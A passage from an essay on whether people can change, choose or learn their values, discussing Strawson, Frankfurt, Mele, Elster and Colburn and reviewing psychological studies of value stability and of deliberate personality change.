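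Strawson explains "ultimate" responsibility through the story of heaven and hell. If people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that some could justly suffer eternal torment for what they did and others could justly enjoy eternal bliss. *The Bounds of Freedom* also defines it more plainly, as responsibility that would make people deserve punishment or reward even if this served no practical purpose. He concludes that in this sense it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for the colour of their hair.

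The argument doesn't assume determinism. If chance events in the accountant's brain helped her to change, she is no more responsible for them than for her grandmother. Robert Kane thinks people make themselves through struggles like that of his businesswoman, who is torn between her meeting and a stranger in an alley. Her character gives her motives for both choices but doesn't determine which she makes, so Kane holds her ultimately responsible for what she does and for the character it helps to form. Strawson asks why she isn't merely lucky. Kane can fairly reply that she would have acted on a motive of her own either way. But she had both motives before the struggle began, and if nothing about her explains why she acted on one rather than the other, it is hard to credit her with the choice.

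Some people picture a self that stands apart from its character, considers its desires, and then decides. Strawson replies that this self must also decide as it does because of the way *it* is, so the argument applies to it too.

Friedrich Nietzsche mocked the wish for this kind of freedom in an 1886 passage that Strawson quotes. He compared it to Baron Münchhausen lifting himself by his own hair, except that a person must pull himself "out of the swamps of nothingness".

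### The saying attributed to Schopenhauer

The wording "Man can do what he wills, but he cannot will what he wills" comes from Albert Einstein, though people often attribute it to Arthur Schopenhauer. In "My Credo", which the personal website Sloww quotes in German, Einstein credits the words to Schopenhauer and writes that they reconcile him to other people's actions, even painful ones.

In a 2020 reply to *Urgent Need for Examples of "Bumper Stickered" Quotations*, a request on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Dave Wilton calls a similar version a mangling of Schopenhauer's 1839 essay on the freedom of the will. In the passage Wilton quotes, Schopenhauer says he can give all he has to the poor if he wills it, but he can't will it because the opposing motives are too strong. If he had the character of a saint, he could will it, but then he couldn't help willing it.

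Elsewhere in the essay, Schopenhauer comes closer to the popular saying. He writes that you can do what you will, but that at any given moment you can will only one definite thing. This is narrower than Einstein's version because it concerns what a person can will at one moment, with the character and motives he has then. Taken alone, it would allow him to will something different next year.

Schopenhauer separately claimed that character is inborn and never changes, which would rule out any deep change in values. He thought people learn better ways of getting what they want but never acquire new ends. If he was right, the accountant can't come to value anything new. But this is a claim about human psychology, and it doesn't follow from the point about the saint.

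Schopenhauer also saw that asking whether we can will what we will threatens a regress, since we can ask the same about the willing behind that. In a translation excerpted on Sloww, he mocks a man who, when pressed, resorts to "a willing of his willing", and compares this to talking about the self of his self. The mockery is unfair to Frankfurt, whose second-order volitions are ordinary enough. But Schopenhauer is right that pointing to a second-order volition doesn't explain where it came from.

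### What the argument leaves open

Strawson doesn't share Schopenhauer's view that character is fixed. He says that people can change themselves in certain respects, and writes in *The Bounds of Freedom* that a person can "both try and succeed". He denies only that this could make her ultimately responsible for the result, because which changes she aims at, which steps she takes and how well they work all depend on what she was already like.

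The argument is therefore not a reason not to try to change, since an effort can have effects even if earlier events caused it. Suppose two smokers consider joining a stop-smoking programme and only one does. Her upbringing may explain why she joined, but joining may also explain why she no longer smokes at fifty.

The argument also doesn't show that people's values aren't their own, since ownership and responsibility are separate questions. A native English speaker couldn't have chosen her first language, because she would have needed a language to think about the choice, but English is still her language.

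Compatibilists, who hold that responsibility is possible even if determinism is true, reject the step from being responsible for an act to being responsible for how one is. They think a normal, self-aware adult who acts under no compulsion is responsible for what she does, wherever her character came from. Strawson agrees that people can be fully responsible in this sense, and that the sense is an important one. He objects only when compatibilists offer it as a replacement for ultimate responsibility, which he thinks most people believe they have.

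His evidence about what most people believe is thin. He reports that the argument convinced almost all his students, and only two rejected it in fifteen years, both with religious commitments. But students who hear an argument from a lecturer who accepts it aren't a good sample. He also quotes John Patten, a British government minister, who thought it self-evident that each person chooses, while growing up, whether to be good or bad. Kant and Sartre held similar views.

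In one of Strawson's own examples, a man goes to a shop to spend his last ten pounds on a cake and finds someone on the steps collecting for Oxfam. He feels that what he does with the money is entirely up to him. He hasn't considered whether he created his own character, and Strawson thinks that remembering the Basic Argument would not shake his conviction. This suggests, against Strawson's view, that people often hold themselves responsible without requiring that they made themselves, though he takes it as a sign of how deep the illusion goes.

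Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues roughly that common sense is divided. Some of our ideas about responsibility support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it. For instance, we blame a cruel landlord without asking how he became cruel, but hesitate when we hear about his childhood. Hartman concludes that Strawson's argument is unpersuasive because it relies on only one side of this divided opinion. This seems right as a criticism of Strawson's appeal to what everyone believes, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks, on reflection, that we are right to hesitate.

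Another reply to Strawson is that responsibility can grow. He assumes, in effect, that a person can never be more responsible for her later values than she was for the earlier ones that shaped them. If so, an infant, who starts with no responsibility, can never acquire any. But a fluent French speaker once knew no French, and no single lesson made her fluent. Perhaps people likewise become responsible by degrees, as they learn to question what they were taught. Strawson can answer that ultimate responsibility, unlike fluency, by definition cannot come from outside the person. He would be correct, but his argument would then concern a kind of responsibility more remote from ordinary life. The kind that parents hope to see in a child of fourteen, and don't expect in a child of four, does seem to grow. Callard's aspirant, who acquires a value partly through her own work, could have a good deal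 of it.

### Frankfurt's answer to Aristotle

Aristotle thought that people with a settled character can't help acting as it requires, but are still partly responsible for that character because their voluntary acts helped form it. A man becomes self-indulgent by indulging himself, and he could have stopped early on. Strawson's regress begins from this idea, since we can ask what character the man already had when he first indulged himself.

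In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2004) disagrees with Aristotle about what makes a person responsible for her character. He thinks she becomes responsible for it by *taking* responsibility for it. She does this when she identifies with some of her attitudes and dispositions, "whether or not it was" she who caused herself to have them.

Taking responsibility in this sense may involve no effort and little thought. Frankfurt says that people often accept their attitudes in weary resignation, and that they identify with what is in their minds by default. For example, a man who inherited his father's temper has taken responsibility for it if he goes along with it and thinks of his outbursts as what he really feels. He has probably also done so if he sighs that this is just how he is. To escape responsibility, Frankfurt thinks, he would have to renounce the temper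 and struggle conscientiously to keep it from affecting what he does.

Frankfurt applies this even to traits that a person produced. He holds that someone who renounces such a trait remains responsible for having brought it about, but is no longer responsible for its persistence or for anything it makes him do. This is too generous. Consider a man who gambled for fun throughout his twenties, sincerely renounced gambling at forty, and at forty-one tried to resist the urge, failed, and bet his sister's savings. She would hardly accept that he is responsible for having become a gambler but not for the missing money. Aristotle's view explains her complaint better, because the man took up the habit when he could easily have avoided it.

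Frankfurt deliberately addresses a different question from Strawson's. Strawson can ask why one man identifies with his temper while his brother renounces the same temper, and the explanation will lie in how each man already was. Frankfurt can accept this because he never required people to be the ultimate sources of themselves. Rostbøll notes that even in 1987, when Frankfurt wrote that people constitute themselves by deciding, he denied that anyone is free to create his own character causally.

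Strawson suspects that identification explains why people *feel* answerable for their characters without showing that they are. A trait can seem alien to someone only against a background of other traits that don't. And because the person examining her character is herself made up of it, it is unsurprising if she mostly recognizes it as her own. In a note, he suggests that endorsing one's existing nature "from a position of power to change it" might be a limiting case of bringing it about. Frankfurt doesn't require that power, so he could hold even the willing addict responsible.

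Frankfurt's proposal does explain how someone can take responsibility for herself from now on. A woman who takes over a failing shop didn't run up its debts, but she can commit to dealing with them. People can make the same commitment about their tempers, and family and friends often care more about that than about who caused the temper. But the comparison covers only people who knowingly take responsibility for themselves, because the woman agreed to take over the shop, and someone who has identified with his temper by default hasn't agreed to anything.

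### Two people with the same values

Frankfurt says that what counts is our present effort to define and manage ourselves, "and not the story of how we came to be" where we are. The philosopher Alfred Mele tested this kind of view in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two professors.

Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, who is just as talented, has thought for years about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Then, without Beth's knowledge, he has brainwashers give Beth the same hierarchy of values and remove any values that compete with it. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office, and she endorses her new desires as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

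If whether a value is someone's own depends only on the present structure of their desires, Beth's love of philosophy is as much her own as Ann's. Most people who hear the story disagree, and several philosophers have added historical conditions to explain why.

In his 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman counted a desire as autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it when she attended to that process, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from something that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth's new values fail this test because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known what they were doing.

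Beth would have resisted if asked on Monday, before the brainwashing, but by Friday she may be delighted with it. The brainwashers could have made sure of this by also giving her a high opinion of brainwashing. Christman therefore has to rely on his requirement that nothing inhibits her reflection, and that requirement has to cover an influence that leaves her perfectly able to reflect, but only with the values the dean wanted her to have.

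Mele's own condition concerns the abilities Beth had before the change to assess her values and to strengthen or weaken them over time. The brainwashers bypassed these abilities. Mele holds that a value isn't authentically a person's own if she acquired it through such a bypass, can't in practice get rid of it, and didn't arrange the bypass herself. The last clause exempts cases like that of a smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove her craving. The hypnotist may also bypass her powers of reflection, but he does so because she used those powers in deciding to hire him.

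The new father whose child suddenly matters more to him than anything else is a difficult case for Mele. He didn't reason his way to this love, he couldn't now get rid of it, and lack of sleep and hormones may largely explain it. Yet hardly anyone would deny that the love is his own. Mele could answer that nothing disabled the father's judgement, and that he could have kept his distance if he had seen reason to. But if he would have come to love the child whatever he thought, the main difference between him and Beth may be that his love didn't replace values he had worked out and cared about.

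Frankfurt has some support for ignoring how people came to have their values, since people welcome many values that they acquired without their consent. Scanlon would also judge a man by the lasting hatred a neuroscientist had given him. Rostbøll would disagree, because he thinks we need to know how a person came to be satisfied, and Beth's satisfaction happened to her while she slept.

### Sour grapes

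People can acquire values in a doubtful way without being brainwashed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about how they taste.

Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person knows the limits on her options and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Suppose two runners damage their knees and both end up preferring to swim. One tells his friends that running was always a bit mindless, and believes it. The other misses running, decides he doesn't want to keep missing it for years, joins a swimming club and works at enjoying it. They may now have the same preferences and endorse them equally. In Elster's view,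 only the runner who planned the change kept his autonomy.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with this verdict but argues that Elster never satisfactorily explained the difference. Elster called the fox's change "purely causal", but character planning is causal too, unless it somehow escapes causation. Elster also said that adaptation happens behind the person's back. Colburn replies that many other things do too. Hardly anyone gets hungry or sleepy on purpose, for example, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten people's autonomy.

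Elster's remaining suggestion was that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas preferences about preferences shape planned ones. This would fit Frankfurt's hierarchy well. Colburn responds with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband has a strong desire not to wash the dishes and a higher-order desire to have no such disobedient desires. Without noticing, she suppresses her wish to leave the dishes. A higher-order preference has shaped a lower one, but this seems to make her less autonomous, and we may well think her reluctance to wash the dishes represents her better than her ideal of obedience does.

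Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves *covert* influence, meaning that the person has to be unaware of the true explanation of the preference. If the fox admitted to himself that he calls the grapes sour only because they are too high, he could hardly go on believing they are sour. The runner who joined the swimming club can acknowledge the whole explanation and keep swimming, so he can regard his preference as one he decided on for himself.

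The accountant can use this as a test. Suppose she has a mortgage and can't afford to leave her firm. If she comes to love auditing by persuading herself that other careers are shallow, she should expect the love to weaken once she notices why she believes this. If she instead thinks, "I'm going to be here for years, so I'd like to find what is good in it," being stuck is already part of her reason, so knowing that she is stuck doesn't weaken the love.

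The test is less useful in Beth's case. If the brainwashing would have worked just as well had the dean explained it to her throughout, its success didn't depend on her ignorance, so it wasn't covert in Colburn's sense. Self-deception and brainwashing may both take away a person's control over their values, but a test that identifies one may miss the other.

### Whether a historical condition restarts the regress

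Looking at how a person came by her desires, instead of looking for a still higher desire, may avoid the regress of endorsement, but it can lead to a regress of self-creation. This happens if we say that a value is her own only when she acquired it under the guidance of values that were already her own. We must then ask how she acquired those earlier values, and we soon arrive at the four-year-old and her grandmother.

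Christman and Mele avoid this by making their conditions negative. They don't require Ann to have created her values, only that nothing of a certain kind, such as brainwashing, interfered. A person's history can meet that condition without containing a first act of self-creation.

The same problem arises in early childhood, as with the man whose family taught him at six to despise foreigners. Christman asks whether he would have resisted had he attended to what was happening, but the answer depends on which values he would have used to judge it. At six he had mostly the values his family had given him, and they would have given him no reason to object. His adult values include the contempt itself. On Mele's condition, his family bypassed very little, because a six-year-old has few powers of critical reflection to bypass. Both conditions may therefore be satisfied by an upbringing that worries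 many people as much as Beth's treatment does.

Whether the child owns his values may depend on what his upbringing left him able to do. If his parents taught him contempt but also taught him to read widely, listen to people and admit mistakes, he may later lose the contempt by his own efforts. If they taught him that doubt is betrayal, he may never be able to examine it. This condition concerns his history but doesn't require him to have chosen any of it, so it doesn't start a regress. It does mean that ownership comes in degrees, and that two people with the same contempt and the same upbringing may own it to different extents because one is better at questioning himself.

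Strawson and Frankfurt agree more than they appear to about the origin of values. Both see no deep difference between Ann and Beth, because Ann didn't create herself either. Strawson infers that neither woman is ultimately responsible for what she values, while Frankfurt infers that either may take responsibility for it. Anyone who wants to treat the two women differently has to explain why getting values from a dean is worse than getting them from a grandmother.

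Beth's sudden passion for the office seems foreign partly because the dean wronged her, but that can't be the whole explanation. If lightning had rearranged her brain in exactly the same way, nobody would have wronged her, and the passion would still seem foreign. In both cases, Beth loses values she had spent years working out and has no part in choosing what replaces them. If her grandmother had taught her to love philosophy, that teaching would not have destroyed any such values, because Beth would not yet have had them.

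This loss is in Beth's past, and what she does afterwards can change how far her new values are her own. Suppose she learns what the dean did, reads her old diaries, takes a year away from the university, and finds that she still wants to go back. She is judging partly by values he implanted, just as Ann judges partly by values she absorbed as a child. After ten years of this, it would be harsh to tell her that her life's work isn't hers, though she would still have good reason to sue the dean.

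## What studies show about changing values

Psychologists study how values change by asking thousands of people what matters to them, then asking them again years later. Most of this research uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values and the questionnaires that go with it.

### How psychologists measure values

Schwartz thinks of values as broad goals that guide people's lives, and he distinguishes ten. Power, achievement, hedonism, security, tradition and conformity mean roughly what they do in ordinary speech. Stimulation is a taste for novelty and challenge, and self-direction is independence of thought and action. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature.

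Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with values that have similar aims next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) describe the two main oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

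*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard questionnaires for measuring values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (supremely important). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier, because respondents read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who thinks it important to be successful, and say how similar each one is to them.

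People tend to rate almost every value as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose a man rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 1. His average is 4, so his scores are +2, +1 and −3. If he later raises power to 4 and keeps his other ratings the same, his average rises to 5 and his score for benevolence falls to +1. The lower score makes him seem to care less about his friends, although only his rating of power has changed.

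An importance rating is also a poor guide to whether someone values a thing for its own sake. The accountant might rate security very highly because she supports her mother. If her mother died, the rating could drop without any change in her final values. The categories are also broad enough to miss large changes in a person's life. She could come to love auditing and still give the same answers about all ten values. And the questionnaires record what people *believe* they value, which can be mistaken. The mother in Frankfurt's example, who planned to give up her child and found she couldn't, might have answered incorrectly the day before.

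### How stable values are over the years

Researchers usually measure rank-order stability, which is how closely people keep their position relative to others over time. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means that everyone kept their place, and 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. If everyone came to value security more by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, so researchers also track average scores.

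Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. Rank-order stability over the twelve years averaged 0.44. They also compared each person's own ordering of nine values at the start and end, and this "profile stability" averaged 0.61. The youngest generation changed most:

| Generation (birth years) | Rank-order stability | Profile stability |
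|---|---|---|
| Silent generation (1925–1945) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Generation X (1965–1979) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Millennials (1980–1992) | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Much of the change suggested by the correlation of 0.44 is probably noise. The correlation between consecutive surveys, only one to three years apart, was about 0.53. If people had answered with perfect accuracy and their values had drifted at random by this much each time, the correlation across all six gaps would have been about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. It was actually 0.44, so many of the short-term differences must come from passing moods and imprecise answers. If this noise would limit the correlation to about 0.53 even when values stayed the same, the underlying values had a stability of roughly 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 0.83.

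Following the same people also separates the effects of age from those of generation. Older Dutch people value hedonism less than younger ones, but hedonism didn't change reliably within any generation over the twelve years, so the difference seems to depend on when people were born rather than on their age. Other values did change with age. Millennials came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power.

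Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered the first. These people were older and slightly better educated than the rest, and people who went through major upheavals may have been more likely to drop out.

Smallenbroek and colleagues found a similar pattern in two German studies lasting 18 and 26 years. Values kept changing until about age 40, with self-transcendence and conservation becoming more important and self-enhancement less so. Such long studies are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) counts only these German studies and the Dutch one as taking a true lifespan approach.

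### Whether the most important values change least

Averages across all values may be a poor guide to a person's *fundamental* values. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. They showed people five values at a time and asked which were most and least important, instead of asking for ratings. This forces people to choose between values they would otherwise rate equally highly.

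The correlation between the two years averaged 0.55 for values, compared with 0.75 for personality traits. Lake and colleagues then estimated the correlation at different levels of how important a value was to people. For power over resources, it was 0.25 among people who cared little about it (around the 20th percentile) and 0.92 among those who cared a lot (around the 80th). Across all values, the average correlation at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for traits.

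Lake and colleagues found that, for most values, stability declined steadily with importance. They argue that it would instead drop sharply below the top if people were just surer of their top choices and answered the rest at random. They suggest that people act more often on the values they consider important, and that acting on a value strengthens it.

Benevolence was an exception. For both caring and dependability, the correlation was 0.50 at the 20th and 80th percentiles. Lake and colleagues think this is because nearly everyone is under pressure to be kind. A man who cares little about kindness still visits his aunt in hospital, so his behaviour may reflect the social norm more than his own priorities. Security also showed a less regular pattern, perhaps for the same reason.

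These results suggest that a person's central values are harder to shift than the overall averages imply. They don't show that people can't change those values, since nobody asked the participants to try.

### Incoherent values and later change

Frankfurt's theory implies that deliberate change is possible mainly for people who are already divided. The closest evidence comes from *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 13 long-term samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents aged about 6 to 18 at the start.

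Daniel and colleagues counted a child's values as incoherent if they fitted Schwartz's circle badly. They placed the values on a map and put each child nearest to the values he or she rated highly. A girl who cares equally about independence and obedience is harder to place than one who cares about independence and novelty but not obedience, because independence and obedience are on opposite sides of the map.

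Children whose values initially fitted a standard pattern poorly tended to change more afterwards. Daniel and colleagues calculated 88 correlations between poor fit and later change, of which 80 were positive and statistically significant. The combined correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.40 and differed very little by age. They were higher when fit was measured against the pattern typical of the child's own sample than against Schwartz's theoretical circle.

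Daniel and colleagues don't claim to know why. Conflicting values may make children uncomfortable or be hard to act on together, or children may gradually absorb a more coherent set from the people around them. The apparent change may also be measurement error. Children who misread the questions or answer carelessly will seem to have incoherent values and will probably give different answers next time, so their values will appear to change even if they haven't. Researchers could check this by giving the questionnaire twice in one week and studying only the children who gave the same incoherent answers both times.

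Even without this problem, the finding would only partly support Frankfurt. The divided people he describes have conflicting attitudes about which of their desires should move them, but a child can value both independence and obedience without wishing to be rid of either.

### Why comparing different groups isn't enough

Long-term studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare different people at different times. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) uses this method with 1,328 students at a German university. Each January from 2019 to 2022, students in a decision theory course rated twelve values while working through a real career decision.

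Students' average score for family and partner fell from 12.7 in January 2020 to 7.8 in January 2021, during Germany's second lockdown, then rose to 10.3 a year later. Hannes and colleagues suggest that students stuck at home had tired of their families. The score for nature rose during the lockdown and then fell. Hannes and colleagues call this pattern a "bounce-back effect".

But the students were different each year, so we can't tell whether any individual changed. Suppose half of one year's students score family at 20 and half at 0, for an average of 10. If only 40 percent of the next year's students score it at 20 and the rest at 0, the average falls to 8, though nobody has changed their mind. The Aachen students' scores for intellectual fulfilment fell significantly between 2019 and 2020 even before Germany's first COVID-19 case, and Hannes and colleagues looked for an event that might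 explain the fall but found none.

The researchers reply that the groups were similar, and that following the same students would have mixed the effects of the pandemic with the normal effects of going to university. The second point is fair, but a study could allow for the normal effects of university by comparing those students with others followed through university before the pandemic.

People's values can change even when the average doesn't. Hannes and colleagues describe an Italian study by Michele Vecchione that measured values twice during 2020. The averages stayed the same, but individuals differed significantly in how much they changed, so some must have moved in one direction and some in the other.

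### Two routes to a change in values

The psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin proposed in 2011 that values change either automatically or through effort. In automatic change, something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind without deliberate thought. For example, a bilingual woman may care more about tradition while she is speaking her grandparents' language. The effect soon fades unless something keeps triggering it, such as living in a town where everybody speaks that language.

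Bardi and Goodwin describe an effortful route to value change, in which a person consciously reconsiders her priorities, perhaps because of a new job or because someone has challenged her. The change tends to fade unless she returns to the question or begins to live differently. They allow that a single powerful event can sometimes change a person's values for good.

They list five things that can start the process. Priming, as with the grandparents' language, works mainly through the automatic route. Persuasion and the wish to be consistent work mainly through the effortful one. Identifying with an admired person and adapting to a new group can work through either.

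The effortful route to value change needn't begin with a wish to change. A man who loses his job may think hard about what matters to him in order to decide how to live, and his values may change as a result. According to Russo and colleagues, people are usually satisfied with their values and so have no motive to change them, as the self-protection argument also predicts.

### Experiments that try to change values

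Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, designed to change how important people think certain values are. Most were aimed at increasing benevolence or universalism. Every study found some significant effect, and the reported effect sizes were generally small to medium.

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv tried to make Israeli students more benevolent in a half-hour session. The students read evidence that helping others is good for the helper and more common than people think. They ticked off kind things they had done, described one, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. A control group did similar tasks about personality. Among 36 students, the effect on benevolence and universalism was 0.53 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 46 students, the effect on helpful behaviour was 0.64. In another, with 58, an effect of 0.43 on values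 remained after four weeks.

In a British experiment, Maio and colleagues showed 175 students a made-up ranking of values, attributed to their peers, and had them compare it with their own. The students then rated the values at the top of the false ranking as more important and the opposite values as less important. In a German experiment, 154 teenagers either did a puzzle or watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, about a young man who gives up his possessions to live in the wilderness. Those who watched the scenes came to care more about universalism (0.40) and less about conservation (0.53).

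In other experiments, researchers asked people to think about why they held a value. Maio and Olson suspected that people pick up widely shared values without hearing anyone question them, and so have few reasons ready. They asked students to list reasons why values such as equality were or weren't important to them, and the students then rated those values as more important. Bernard and colleagues found that students who had written arguments for or against equality held on to it better when they later read an essay attacking it. These findings fit Taylor's claim that people can change a value by putting it into words, although the students may only have felt more confident about a value they already had.

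The largest effects came from a study of four people who lived in a sealed space habitat for 180 days. They came to care less about power and universalism and more about benevolence, and the changes in universalism and benevolence were around two standard deviations. Russo and colleagues think this shows how powerfully having to adapt to a new life can affect values. But with only four people and no control group, the study can't show how much of the change came from the confinement.

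Only two of the studies checked whether a change lasted, one after four weeks and the other after three months. In the three-month study, by Hirose, Japanese participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value. Their ratings rose at first, but after three months only protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still rated higher. Russo and colleagues note that public debate in Japan at the time may have helped keep the last two high.

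The review found other weaknesses. Most participants were female undergraduates, most of the work took place in laboratories, and seven experiments didn't measure values beforehand. Journals are also less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, so the uniformly positive results are weaker evidence than they seem.

A student who has just written an essay praising kindness may also rate kindness highly because the experimenter obviously wants that or because a lower rating would look inconsistent. Arieli's results on behaviour partly address this worry, but they are still weak evidence of a new final value, because the students had just learned that helping others benefits the helper.

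Russo and colleagues describe these changes as voluntary, but the experimenters chose which values to promote, and participants hadn't taken part because they wanted to change their values. The studies show that other people can shift someone's values a little, at least for a while, but not whether people can change their own.

### People who want a different personality

Research on personality comes closer to that question, because many of its participants want to be different. According to the 2023 paper *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, about 60 percent of young adults across many countries want to change their personality. In *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*, Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues studied attempts to do so among 13,278 students in 55 countries.

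A trait is a tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways, whereas a value is a goal. Someone can be shy and still value friendship highly. Evidence about traits is therefore only indirect evidence about values, but wanting to be more outgoing has much in common with wanting to want something. The accountant's wish to be curious about her files, for example, is partly a wish for a different trait.

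In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), the psychologists Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley reported two sixteen-week experiments. People who began with a goal of increasing a trait tended to increase in it, by their own reports of both the trait and their daily behaviour. Hudson and Fraley also designed two programmes to help them change. The one that worked taught people to make specific plans that tied an action to a situation, such as "If I'm early for class on Tuesday, I'll talk to the person next to me." The other programme had no effect.

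The participants reported on themselves repeatedly for four months, which could have kept reminding them of their goals, so these results may not show that wanting to change is enough to produce some change. Erica Baranski and colleagues followed people who wanted to change but had no programme to help them. Neuroscience News' *Want to change your personality?* reports that these people found it hard to change on their own.

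Hudson and his colleagues (2018) more directly separated wanting to change from acting on it. They offered people challenges, which were small behaviours typical of the trait each person wanted. Accepting challenges didn't predict any change in the trait, whereas completing them did. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign who completed the challenges. Those who did may have wanted the change more, had easier lives that term, or already started to change.

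A trial with a waiting list deals with this problem better. Everyone in it wants to change and chance decides who starts first, so the wish to change can't explain a difference between the groups. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial with 1,523 adults and a smartphone app that coached them for three months. Participants chose a trait to increase or decrease, and those on the waiting list started a month later than the rest. The group that started at once changed more than the group that was waiting.

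Over the programme, people who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and people who wanted less of one reported a decrease of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases, though they rated them smaller, at 0.35, and they didn't reliably notice the decreases. Someone who worries less may feel very different without seeming much different to her husband. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended, but by then the waiting group had also been coached, so there was no uncoached group left for comparison.

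People's desires still seem to influence which traits change. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (2022) reports that the largest changes were in anxiety, sociability, productivity and organization. The first three are among the traits people most often say they want to change. Participants may have put more effort into the exercises that mattered most to them.

Personality traits can also change during clinical treatments that weren't designed to change them. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (2024) cites a review of 207 studies of such treatments, in which patients became less prone to negative emotion and more extraverted. Most of these patients presumably wanted to feel better, but they may not have wanted to become more extraverted.

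Nearly all this research relies on self-reports, and people who have spent weeks trying to be calmer have a motive to say they are. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a test of automatic associations, which is harder to fake. In the study, 165 younger and older adults took eight weekly classes on managing emotions and getting on with others. Participants reported becoming more emotionally stable and more extraverted, and the older adults reported as much change as the younger ones, but the association test showed a change only in extraversion.

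Küchler and colleagues also expected that people whose week-to-week behaviour changed most would change most in how they saw themselves. This was true of emotional stability but not of extraversion. Doing the exercises helps, but changes in behaviour lead to changes in personality less directly than the results on challenges suggest.

People who take part in programmes to change their personality usually change modestly. In *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (2024), Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn pooled trials of these programmes and found an average change of 0.22 standard deviations from before to after. In *The process and mechanisms of personality change* (2024), Jackson and Wright conclude that people would find it hard to cultivate a completely different personality.

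### What this means for the three views

Frankfurt's view that people find their values fits the evidence that important values are stable. But people might equally have learned those values at seven, or committed themselves to them at twenty, and acted on them ever since. Lake and colleagues' explanation, that acting on a value strengthens it, fits these possibilities at least as well as it fits Frankfurt's view. Evidence that people who embrace a "new" value had been acting on it before they noticed would better support Frankfurt, but none of these studies tested for this.

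The finding about challenges is evidence against the idea that someone can acquire a value just by deciding to. Sartre came close to this idea, but he thought people prove what they value only by acting, so he would expect a decision without action to achieve little. Chang would say that a commitment gives people reasons whether or not it changes how they feel, a claim that personality questionnaires can't test.

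The evidence best fits the view that people learn their values, since lasting changes seem to need time and repeated practice. But practice isn't always learning in Callard's sense. A shy man who talks to strangers for eight weeks may just get used to it. He also knew from the start why he wanted to be less shy, whereas Callard's music student can't yet see what is good about music. Callard would call the shy man's change self-cultivation rather than aspiration, which researchers have hardly begun to study.

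A study that could distinguish between the three views would have to recruit people who want to acquire a value. Suppose researchers recruited 800 people who wish they cared more about nature. They would first look for signs that these people already cared, such as old donations or friends' recollections. Then they would randomly assign them to four groups. One would make a solemn commitment to nature, one would go on weekly walks with a good naturalist, one would do both, and one would do neither.

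Two years after the walks ended, the researchers would see who volunteers to spend a Saturday clearing a polluted stream when it offers no company, exercise or praise. If people find their values, the volunteers should come mainly from those who had shown earlier signs of caring, whichever group they were in. If people choose their values, the commitment should make a difference even without the walks. If people learn their values, the walks should produce volunteers even among those who had shown no earlier interest, and these volunteers should also be able to point out things in a hedgerow that they hadn't noticed before.

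The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an earlier sign of loving nature. Otherwise, a defender of Frankfurt could always say that the new volunteers had loved it all along, just as Stigler and Becker could always add another hidden taste.
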